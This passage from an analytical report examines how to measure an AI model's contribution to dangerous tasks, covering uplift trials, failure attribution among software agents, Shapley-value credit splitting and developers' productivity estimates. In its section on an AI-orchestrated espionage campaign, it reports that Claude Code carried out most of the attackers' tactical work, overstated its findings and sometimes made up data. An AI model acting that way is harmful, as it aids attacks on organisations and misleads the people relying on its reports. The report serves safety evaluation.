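These counts also leave out the internet-only arm. Hong and colleagues found similar rates of correct requests in both arms, but requests poorly predicted what participants used. Checking the internet-only arm's notebooks in the same way would show whether those participants chose wrongly as often. If they did, the models' bad advice left people no worse off than the internet did, and better advice could still produce uplift.

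A small new experiment could test the 41% figure by giving every novice the right materials and method and then letting them do the bench work. If capable people had been failing because of wrong choices, about 41% should succeed. If all 31 would have failed regardless, the rate should be closer to 12 of 60, or 20%. About 40 participants would usually be enough to tell the two possibilities apart.

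### Ablation among software agents

Software engineers have long looked for faults by changing one part of a program or its input and running it again. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the traditional methods assume largely predictable components, while systems built from language models can behave differently on every run. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards, came to ablation through a related problem called credit assignment. When several agents earn a single reward, training works better if each agent gets credit for what it contributed.

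Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, describe a procedure for removing an agent. In their example, a planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a second agent queries a database, and a third interprets the results. To remove the database agent, researchers replay the original record up to that agent's first turn. From then on, the agent does nothing or a fixed reference model takes its place, and the other two agents write new messages in response to what now happens. The proposal is theoretical, and Yang and colleagues leave experiments to later work.

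*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a simpler version. A planner divides a question among worker agents, and each worker's credit is the score for the final answer minus the score with that worker masked out. Since an answer scores either 1 or 0, a worker gets 1 if removing it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and −1 if removing it does the opposite. Systems trained with this credit and two other rewards averaged 32.6 on four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 for the best earlier method. This suggests that the credit is useful for training, although the other rewards may explain part of the gain. It doesn't establish that the credit accurately measures each worker's contribution.

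The planner's credit is instead a fixed multiple of the workers' average positive credit, because the planner influences the answer mainly through the tasks it sets. A person working with a model is often in the planner's position, because they decide what to ask and when to stop. Removing the person usually leaves no work to continue, so ablation measures the model's part much better than the person's.

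### Finding the step that caused a failure

Automated failure attribution is a growing area of research on identifying the agent and the step responsible when a group of software agents fails. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the problem along with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by 127 systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

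Under that definition, the later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Applying it to the laboratory trial would mean assuming that everyone who received the right materials then did the bench work properly, but nobody knows whether they did.

Accuracy at finding the responsible agent or step has improved since 2025, but it is still limited.

| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
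|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues (April 2026), reading the records | 220 failures with complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same study, with reruns | Same failures | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October) | Who&When, short records | 66.7% | 52.4% |
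| The same study | Who&When, long records | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The last two rows give the best result in each column. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, GPT-5.6 Terra at finding the step in short records, and Claude Opus 4.8 at finding it in long ones. The short records average nine steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess would find the right step about 11% of the time in short records and 3% in long ones. The percentages for the long records are all multiples of 1/28, so there were probably only 28 long records. If so, the 39.3% represents 11 correct answers, one more than the next best models got.

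Part of the difficulty may be getting models to use what they have already computed. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models. For one model, a classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short records, while the best prompting method found it in 14.3%.

Chen and colleagues found that complete records improved accuracy much more than rerunning the work did. Their method proposed candidate steps, restarted the system from each one and checked whether the outcome changed, but this raised accuracy in finding the right step by only three percentage points. A method that only read the records found the right step 30% of the time when they were complete and 17% when they held the agents' outputs but no instructions or other inputs. Chen and colleagues also estimate that records of outputs alone are too incomplete to settle at least 21% of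 the cases in Who&When.

The same is probably true of records of people. Chat logs alone would not have shown what participants in the laboratory trial used at the bench, and the notebooks gave a different account. Evaluators who want to analyse a trial afterwards should therefore keep search histories, uploaded images and notebooks as well as the conversations.

These accuracy figures all measure agreement with human experts' judgments about which step was to blame, not with a known truth. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases. Chen and colleagues' experts disagreed at first, more often about the step than about the agent.

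The two collections also use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose one agent states something false, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When blames the first agent if correcting its statement would have made the task succeed. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the task was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. If a model suggests the wrong material and a novice who should have caught the mistake misses it, the model is at fault under the first rule and the novice under the second. The first rule is more useful for a safety assessment, because a later model might not make the mistake, while novices will probably keep missing such errors.

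### When a backup route hides a contribution

Removing one unit at a time can make important help look worthless. Suppose a person completes a task 90% of the time with a particular fact and 10% of the time without it. The model provides the fact in its fifth message and again in its twentieth.

| What evaluators remove | Success rate | Apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | |
| The fifth message | 90% | 0 points |
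| The twentieth message | 90% | 0 points |
| Both messages | 10% | 80 points |

Removing or replacing one message at a time would suggest that neither mattered, although together they raised the success rate from 10% to 90%. The Shapley value would give each message part of the credit, because it averages over every order in which the messages could be added. Yang and colleagues regard low credit for duplicated work as an advantage in training, because it discourages agents from repeating one another, but in a safety assessment low credit could make a dangerous model look harmless.

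Zero is the correct answer if the backup is a public manual that the person would have consulted anyway, because the model then added nothing for that person. If the backup is the same model, or another model released at the same time, it shouldn't count as part of the baseline, so zero is wrong. Evaluators can avoid the worst mistakes by first removing everything that came from models and then testing smaller units. Testing every combination of messages is rarely practical, since 20 model messages can be combined in more than a million ways.

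Messages that remain in the record can cause a similar error. If evaluators delete an answer but keep the person's next message, which thanks the model and repeats the key point, the information is still there. Everything after the deletion has to be written again, with someone playing the person.

### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

A language model can play the person cheaply and as many times as evaluators like. It can also start each run with no memory of the last one, which no human participant can do. But it imitates a novice poorly in ways that matter for measuring uplift. The model may already contain the biology knowledge a novice lacks, and telling it to act ignorant doesn't remove that knowledge. It may also write clearer questions than a real beginner would. Since the 2025 models did much worse with poor prompts, simulated users who wrote good ones would have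 made those models look more helpful than they were.

Real people also change over eight weeks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and between the second week and the eighth they became less convinced that the models were helping. Losing confidence may have led them to ignore good advice as well as bad. Some participants gave up altogether. A simulated user would have to reproduce this behaviour, and in lab work it would also have to invent the results of its experiments.

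Evaluators could check a simulation against the trial before relying on it. They would give simulated participants the same backgrounds and 2025 models as the real ones, then see whether about 33 in 60 used the right materials and whether their mistakes and prompts resembled those in the trial. A match would be encouraging but not sufficient, because people may treat a better model differently, perhaps by trusting it sooner. The simulation should also predict the results of a trial with a newer model before anyone sees them.

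Until a simulation passes such a test, simulated users are best limited to short, computer-based stages whose answers evaluators can check. In those stages, they can help evaluators find prompts that cause a model to make mistakes, or compare how models handle clear, vague and mistaken questions. They can't show how many novices would complete laboratory work, and a decision about a capability threshold shouldn't depend on them.

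New participants are a better substitute for the original person. Researchers could give novices the record of someone else's work up to the model's answer, then randomly assign them either that answer or a replacement before they continue. Having only read the record, the novices would lack the first person's experience of doing the work. But they would be real beginners, and the difference between the two groups' results would measure what the original answer contributed. Choosing materials for the cloning task needs only a computer, so a study of that step might take days instead of weeks.

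## Splitting credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value is the average of what a participant adds, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined the work, so help that has a backup still gets some credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. The shares always add up to the total, so the model's share is a definite fraction of the result. That fraction can be very different from how much the danger would fall if a company withdrew the model.

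### From success rates to shares

Shapley's method starts from a cooperative game, which is a set of players and a value for every group of them. Here the players are the person and the model, and a group's value is its success rate. The group with nobody in it has a value of zero. Player i's share is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include player i. Here v is the value of a group, s is the number of players in S, and n is the number in the whole game. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is player i's marginal contribution to the group.

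Two players can join in only two orders. A model that joins first adds whatever it achieves alone, and a model that joins second adds its uplift. Each order counts for half, so the formula reduces to:

Model's share = ½ × (model alone) + ½ × (both together − person alone)

In the invented example, the person succeeds 10% of the time alone, the model 20% and the pair 60%. The model adds 20 points on its own and 50 when it joins the person, so its share is the average, 35 points. The person adds 10 points alone and 40 when joining the model, for a share of 25. The two shares add up to the pair's 60.

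Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions, usually called the fairness axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the value of the whole group |
| Symmetry | Players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares |
| Nullity | A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing |
| Additivity | If two games are added together, each player's shares in them are added too |

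The example shows why only one split meets these conditions. Its success rates are the sum of three simpler games: one worth 10 points that needs only the person, one worth 20 that needs only the model, and one worth 30 that needs both. By nullity and efficiency, the person gets all of the first game and the model gets all of the second. By symmetry, they split the third evenly, with 15 points each. By additivity, the person's total is 25 points and the model's is 35.

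The even split of the 30 joint points comes from the symmetry axiom. Nothing in the data shows that the person and the model each caused half. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) considers additivity the harder axiom to defend. Additivity suits a test where the total score is the sum of the scores on separate questions. It is less natural for a chain of laboratory steps that all have to succeed, because the chance of completing them all isn't the sum of the chances at each step.

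### What an uplift trial leaves out

An uplift trial with two arms tests the person alone and the person with the model, so it measures how much the model adds to the person's success rate. The model's share is the average of that gain and the model's success rate alone, which needs a separate test. If a trial finds success rates of 10% for the person alone and 60% with the model, and nobody has tested the model alone, its share could be anywhere from 25 percentage points, if it would always fail alone, to 55, if it would do as well as the pair.

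The missing half can also change the share when the danger stays the same. Suppose a new version of the model succeeds alone 40% of the time instead of 20%, while people who use it still succeed 60% of the time. Its share rises from 35 points to 45. The rise might matter to someone worried about the model acting without a person, but it is better to measure that risk directly.

At a laboratory bench, a language model alone scores zero, so its share is always half its uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which makes the model's share −0.7 points. The approximate 90% interval goes from between −8 and +5 points to between −4 and +2.5, which looks more precise only because every number has been halved. A developer that reported shares for bench work would make every gain look half as large without adding information.

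Computer-based studies sometimes provide all the scores needed to calculate the Shapley value. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 10.4% alone and 41.3% with models, while the average model scored 41.1% alone. With no allowance for guessing, the models' share is 36 points and the novices' is 5.3, so the models get 87% of the credit. For a safety decision, the uplift of 31 points is more useful because it shows how much more novices can do with models.

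### Where the scale starts

Someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right on a multiple-choice test, so the baseline should be the score from random guessing rather than zero. Riedl and Weidmann's test used questions from the dataset described in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Each question had four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

Llama scored 39% alone and raised people's scores from 55.5% to about 71.5%, a gain of 16 points. GPT-4o scored 71% alone and raised people's scores to about 79.5%, a gain of 24 points.

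Llama alone scores 14 points above the 25% floor, and it adds 16 points to people's scores. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 15 points. GPT-4o alone scores 46 points above the floor and adds 24 to people's scores, so its share is 35 points. GPT-4o adds one and a half times as much to people's scores as Llama does, but its Shapley share is more than twice as large.

The uplift doesn't depend on where the scale starts, because the floor cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. But raising the floor by one point lowers each player's Shapley share by half a point.

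| Score treated as zero | Llama and its partner | Llama's fraction | GPT-4o and its partner | GPT-4o's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.5 and 44 | 38% | 47.5 and 32 | 60% |
| 25%, guessing among four options | 15 and 31.5 | 32% | 35 and 19.5 | 64% |
| 33%, guessing after ruling one out | 10.8 and 27.3 | 28% | 30.8 and 15.3 | 67% |

Raising the floor, the score that counts as zero, lowers Llama's percentage of the credit and raises GPT-4o's, because it takes the same number of points from both and Llama has fewer to begin with. Anyone who reports a percentage of the credit therefore has to state the floor they used.

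The method of testing the model alone matters even more. Chang and colleagues tested each model 50 times per question with each of several methods. In one, the model saw five worked examples and had to reply with a single letter. In another, it answered freely, and GPT-4o extracted the chosen option. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, the letter-only scores average 39% for Llama and 71% for GPT-4o, which match the figures used above. The free-text scores average about 64% and 87%.

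With the free-text scores and a 25% floor, Llama's share rises from 15 points to about 27.5 and GPT-4o's from 35 to about 43. The uplift stays the same, but the synergy changes because it depends on how well the model does alone. People using GPT-4o seemed to beat GPT-4o alone by about 9 points with the letter-only scores, but they fall about 7 points short of it with the free-text scores. The synergy with Llama shrinks from 16 points to about 7.5.

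Free text is probably the fairer test, since real users don't force a chatbot to answer with one letter. Chang and colleagues found that free-text scores were also much better at predicting the scores of people working with the models, with an average error of 10 percentage points, compared with 21 for single-letter answers. So the gains over GPT-4o alone are much less certain than the gains over people alone.

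### Two models that do the same job

Suppose a person succeeds 10% of the time alone and 60% of the time with either of two interchangeable models. Having both is no better than having one, and without a person the models achieve nothing. Three players can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Person adds | Model A adds | Model B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, A, B | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Person, B, A | 10 | 0 | 50 |
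| A, person, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, person, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, person | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, person | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The shares do not predict the effect of withdrawing one model or both. If one company withdraws its model, the person switches to the other and still succeeds 60% of the time, so the withdrawal has no effect, even though each model has a share of 8.3 points. If both companies withdraw their models, the success rate falls by 50 points, three times the models' combined share of 16.7 points.

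The shares make more sense as a statement about blame. Each company could say that its model made no difference because the other was available. If both excuses were accepted, nobody would answer for the 50-point rise. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), a blog post about measuring charitable impact, gives a similar example from AI. Ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. No single person made a difference, because the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm. This avoids the conclusion that nobody contributed when any one of the ten would have been enough to cause the harm. It can't settle who is culpable, because it ignores what each person knew or intended.

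Even as a measure of blame, the Shapley value gives odd results as more models become available. With only model A available, A's share is 25 points and the person's is 35. Adding an identical model B leaves the success rate at 60%, but the models' combined share falls from 25 points to 16.7. With k interchangeable models, their combined share is 50 ÷ (k + 1) points, so nine models would share 5 points and the person would have 55. The models would still be responsible for the whole rise from 10% to 60%, in the sense that removing all of them would reverse it.

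The result also depends on who counts as a separate player. If an evaluator treats A and B as a single player called "AI models", their share goes back up to 25. Or suppose a biologist, a computing specialist and a model succeed 60% of the time when they all work together and never otherwise. Each gets 20 points, but if the evaluator counts the two people as one team, the model gets 30.

Sempere acknowledges this problem in an example where a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government is counted as one player and about 45,000 if it is counted as ten indispensable agencies. The formula contains no rule for choosing between these descriptions, so safety evaluators who want to compare shares across studies would have to agree in advance on how to count the players.

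### Orders, groups and interventions

Many of the orders in the average never happen. A novice usually starts with a goal and then consults a model, rather than joining work the model has already begun. Several variants of the Shapley value therefore use only realistic orders or give them more weight. If the person comes first 80% of the time in the 10/20/60 example, the model's share is 0.8 × 50 plus 0.2 × 20, or 44 points. If the person always comes first, the model's share is 50 points, which is its uplift.

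Respecting the order works less well when several companies are involved. If model A came out before its equivalent B, A gets all 50 points and B gets none, so a company could escape any share by releasing second. Sempere makes a similar complaint about a donor who waits until another has paid half the cost of a project, then pays the rest and claims the whole benefit. Averaging over all orders removes the advantage of going second. But zero is the correct measure of what B's release added to a world that already had A.

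The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed to measure voting power, averages a player's contribution over every possible group of other players, whereas the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could join. With two players, both methods give the same shares. With the two interchangeable models, each model adds 50 points to only one of the four possible groups of other players, so it gets 12.5. The person gets 47.5, and the total is 72.5 instead of 60. Scaling the shares down to total 60 gives each model 10.3 points and the person 39.3. The index is a reasonable measure of how often a player matters, but it lacks the Shapley value's main attraction, which is that the shares add up to the total without adjustment.

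Causal versions of the Shapley value treat a player's absence as an intervention and let the other players respond. Suppose that a person who loses access to the model changes plans and succeeds 10% of the time. If evaluators instead delete the model's messages from a record and leave the person's messages as they were, perhaps only 4% of attempts succeed. The model's share is then 38 points instead of 35, because the calculation leaves out the person's ability to adapt. The control arm of a randomised trial measures how often people succeed after adapting, so it is the better source for this rate.

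Some methods named after Shapley don't compute the average that defines his value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents the full formula but, to save computation, scores each worker agent by removing that agent once from the complete team. This shortcut would give both of the two interchangeable models a score of zero. It therefore helps to check which groups the researchers actually measured.

### Credit for routes not taken

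People can often reach the same result in several ways. A novice who succeeds with a model might also have succeeded with a printed manual. Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether credit for the route that someone took can depend on the routes they didn't take. Their theorem, published in November 2026, is that it can't if the rule satisfies efficiency and additivity and never gives anyone negative credit. (A weaker condition than additivity is enough, which requires that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when considered together.)

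The proof treats the model route and the manual route as two separate games. The novice didn't use the manual, so the manual game has no realised value to divide. By efficiency, its shares add up to zero, and since none can be negative, each must be zero. By additivity, credit in the full situation equals credit in the model game plus zero, so the manual has no effect on the credit, however good it was. If symmetry and nullity also hold, the only possible rule is the Shapley value of the route that was taken.

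Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem implies that fair credit can't always encourage people to choose the best route. Suppose a scientist can work alone to produce a result worth 5, or produce one worth 100 that depends entirely on a colleague's work. Fair rules give the scientist 5 for the first and nothing for the second, so a scientist who wants credit chooses the worse result. Rules that drop the weaker form of additivity can avoid this, for example by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route.

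With blame, the incentive is reversed. Suppose a developer's model can either give weak advice that raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, or refuse, in which case the attacker will use a stronger product that raises it by 50. If the model achieves nothing by itself and the developer has no part in the stronger product, the developer's share of the harm is 2.5 points for helping and zero for refusing. A developer that wanted only to minimise its share would refuse, even though that leads to more harm. Refusing may still be the right policy for other reasons, but the share is a poor guide to whether it is.

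The theorem holds the value of each group fixed, but evaluators can still consider other routes when they set those values. In the original example, the person working alone uses textbooks and succeeds 10% of the time. If they would instead use a search engine and succeed 25% of the time, the model's share falls from 35 points to 27.5. The alternative route changes the credit by changing the baseline, as it does in an uplift trial.

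The theorem also assumes that adding a player never makes a group do worse. That assumption fails when novices using a model score lower than the model alone, as they did on several biology benchmarks. A player's share can then be negative. If the model in the original example succeeded 75% of the time alone, the person's share would be half of 10 plus half of −15, or −2.5 points.

### Credit and decisions

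The debate about whether to act on Shapley shares is mostly among people deciding where to give money. Sempere, who admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", argues that donors who each try to maximise the difference they make can leave the world worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both donations and is worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10 units.

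If both donors support the joint project, each can claim to have added 15 units, because the project needs them both. That looks better than the 10 each would add through a separate project, so both choose the joint one, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximise those shares choose the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later essay, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases and warns that counterfactual reasoning can lead people to overcount their own contribution.

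Critics replied with a version in which Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, so Alice's $1,000 produces 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. If she treats Bob's payment as undecided, her Shapley shares are still 7.5 and 10, and choosing the larger share loses 5 units. Another example is closer to the case of interchangeable models. A donor can fund either a programme that will save three lives but that someone else will almost certainly fund anyway, or one that will save a single life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first and one for the second, even though choosing the first would save almost no additional lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same kind of objection in the 1980s to counting each person's share of a total benefit.

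Defenders reply that Bob's payment should count as part of the background once he has made it. This is correct, but it leaves Alice as the only player, and her share is then the difference she makes, so the Shapley value loses much of what made it distinctive. Defenders have a better reply when the other party can still change what they do. Donors deal with each other repeatedly, and if one donor always claims the last, decisive contribution, others may stop making the earlier ones.

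AI companies also respond to one another, but they can take that into account without using shares. Suppose one of the two companies with interchangeable models is deciding whether to withdraw its product. If the other company will keep its product available, the success rate won't change. If there is a 30% chance that the other will follow, the expected fall in the success rate is 30% of 50 points, or 15 points. If a regulator can make both withdraw, the fall is 50 points. Each of these figures is useful for a decision, and none matches the Shapley figures of 8.3 and 16.7 points.

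The critics therefore have the stronger case on decisions about releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model, because those decisions depend on estimates of what will happen under each option, including how others will react. Shapley shares are better suited to dividing something after the event, such as compensation costs among companies whose products would each have been enough to cause the harm. Charging each company only for the difference it made would then raise nothing, because the harm would have happened without it. The companies would still have to agree on who counts as a player and what baseline to measure from.

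### How researchers have used it so far

No published study of dangerous capabilities appears to have used the Shapley value to split a result between a person and a model. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which concern what a user gains from a model. They recommend measuring the model's marginal advantage over tools already available. This is a difference between two conditions, and it doesn't assign the person a share of the result.

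Related fields do use the method. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each message from one speaker in a conversation as a player. To value a group of messages, it rebuilds the conversation with only those messages and their replies, then has language models continue it to the end twice and score the results. It uses the shares to train a model for negotiation and other social tasks. In the earlier example, where either of two messages containing the same fact is enough to raise success from 10% to 90%, this approach would give each message 40 percentage points instead of zero.

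Every extra message doubles the number of groups, so Feng and colleagues sample at most 200 groups per conversation and estimate the shares by regression. Both speakers in their study are language models, so the researchers can restart a conversation as often as they like. Nobody could run even 200 versions of a person's eight weeks of work with a model.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace a dangerous outcome to individual actions by software agents. The value of a group of actions is how far those actions move the risk from a safe baseline, so an action that never changes the risk gets no share. The division is unique only once someone has chosen the baseline, though the paper describes it as unique and fair.

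The closest work on dangerous capabilities is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how AI changes the expected harm, using nine human experts for one kind and simulated experts for estimates at scale. It then divides the increase among four risk factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Seven of the nine models showed an increase with the AI systems of the time, and no single factor was the main cause across all of them.

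Shapley values suit this problem because the factors multiply. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, so that expected harm rises by 5, from 1 to 6. More attackers would add 1 on their own, or 3 if the chance of success had already tripled, so their share is the average, 2. The higher chance of success likewise gets a share of 3. But a safeguard that completely prevented the growth in attackers would cut the harm from 6 to 3, a larger reduction than the attackers' share of 2. A defender choosing between safeguards should compare such reductions directly. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

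## Expert estimates and counts of work done

Developers preparing a release often have no control arm, meaning a group that attempts the task without the model. Some ask graders or participants to imagine how such a group would have done. Others count how much of the work the model did and treat that share as its contribution.

### Imagining the control arm

In Anthropic's crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5, every team had the model, so graders estimated how long people without AI would have needed to produce the same plans. Anthropic puts the time at 40 to 95 working days, for plans that two-person teams wrote in 16 hours.

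Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimates imply that the teams worked about 20 to 48 times as fast with the model. But if the graders were picturing one person working alone, the labour fell by a factor of only 10 to 24, because two people working for two days put in four days of labour. Either would be a very large gain, but the figure is rough because it changes by a factor of two depending on how the graders read the question.

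For Mythos 5.2, introduced in November 2026, Anthropic used two other scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. In system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

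The drop from 40 or more days to 15 doesn't show that the newer model helps less, because the tasks and baselines were different. The Mythos 5 graders imagined people with no AI, while "without Claude Mythos 5.2" could include people using an older model. The participants' answers don't narrow down the time needed by much, because a task that needs 17 hours and one that needs 15 days are both impossible in 16 hours. The organisers chose the 16-hour limit, and a real attacker could take longer.

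Asking how long it would take to reproduce a submission also tends to exaggerate the time saved. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Someone working without the model would probably leave that material out, but a grader who imagines reproducing the whole report has to count the time needed to produce it. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have saved weeks of work on plans that would probably have failed.

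### Perceived and measured benefit

The best-known test of such judgements is a trial that METR ran with software developers. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. Dubach (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

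These developers knew their projects well and had worked both with and without AI, so the trial is strong evidence that a sincere, well-informed estimate can get even the direction of an effect wrong. A grader who sees only a finished plan has much less information. The trial doesn't provide a correction factor for other estimates, and it is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' work.

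METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. Developers who did something else while several AI agents ran also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

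The same problem could affect studies of dangerous capabilities. As models become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, and those who benefit most will be the most likely to refuse. Developers may then rely more on estimates just as people are losing experience of working unaided. METR suggests shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop participants from holding back the work where AI helps most, but people could still refuse to take part.

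Estimates can still be useful for finding where a model helps most. In the second experiment, developers predicted the effect of AI on each task before they knew whether they could use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is modest, but it suggests people may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the size of the effect.

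Perceptions of a model's usefulness can also depend on which arm of a trial people are in. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants with models lost confidence in them between the second week and the eighth, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the users' disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

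A survey of only one arm would have given a misleading trend. The participants without models were imagining how much a model would help, but having one made no detectable difference, on average, to whether participants finished. The doubts of those who used models fit that result better, but they may have underrated the help they got with the early steps, where their arm was ahead. Someone who expected a great deal from a model may judge it against that expectation rather than against working with the internet alone.

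### Counting who did the work

Activity counts seem more objective because they come from logs. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

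Anthropic inferred the model's share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. It doesn't explain what counted as a unit of work, and the share depends heavily on that choice. In one of the report's two worked examples, the model ran for one to four hours and people spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the model ran for two to six hours and people spent five to twenty minutes. People's share is only about 3% to 5% if work is measured by time, but nearly all of it if work is measured by decisions at the points the report treats as critical.

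The count also includes work that achieved nothing. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results. A fast worker that makes many useless attempts therefore gets a bigger share than a slow one that makes a few good ones. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service, so its logs held little or no trace of what the group did elsewhere, including building the system that directed Claude.

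The report drew criticism within days. Toby Murray (2025) observes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many people in the security industry were underwhelmed and thought the AI's role was unclear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in The Stack, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. His charge is about the company's motives and doesn't affect whether the percentage is right. The complaint about the AI's role is more serious, because a well-resourced group using mostly standard open-source tools might have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude.

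A model could now plausibly do most of the steps. In the test by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code completed whole simulated attack chains with almost no human help. But even if the 80% to 90% figure is exactly right, it doesn't show how much less the group would have achieved without the model.

### Why a share of the steps can mislead

Suppose two teams each attempt a job with 20 steps. On the first team, the model does 18 routine steps that ordinary software could do almost as well. On the second, it does only one step, finding out why a process keeps failing, which nobody else on the team can do.

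| Team | Steps done by the model | Success with the model | Success without it | Uplift difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 (90%) | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Second | 1 of 20 (5%) | 50% | 5% | 45 points |

The model does 18 times as many steps for the first team as for the second, but it adds nine times as much to the second team's chance of success. Its contribution depends on how well the team could replace those steps, and logs of completed work don't contain that information.

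Routine work can still matter a lot when labour is scarce. If the model lets the first team attempt 30 targets a month instead of four, the expected number of successes rises from 1.8 to 15, even though the chance of success on each target barely changes. This may better describe the espionage campaign. To test it, someone would have to estimate how many organisations the group could have attacked at once with its staff alone.

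Anthropic's figures for its own research raise the same difficulty. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, but did not believe that its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

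These statements are compatible because writing code is only part of developing software, 25% to 35% of the work according to Dubach. If a model wrote 80% of the code instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only about 1.25 to 1.4 times as fast. This isn't an estimate for Anthropic, since AI research differs from ordinary software development and Claude does more than write code, but it shows how a model can do a very large share of one activity and speed up the whole job only modestly.

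In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Measuring who led the work is better than counting lines of code because it takes direction and judgement into account. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show how quickly people would have done the same work themselves. If the rating method stayed the same, the rise since February is more informative than the 26% figure itself.

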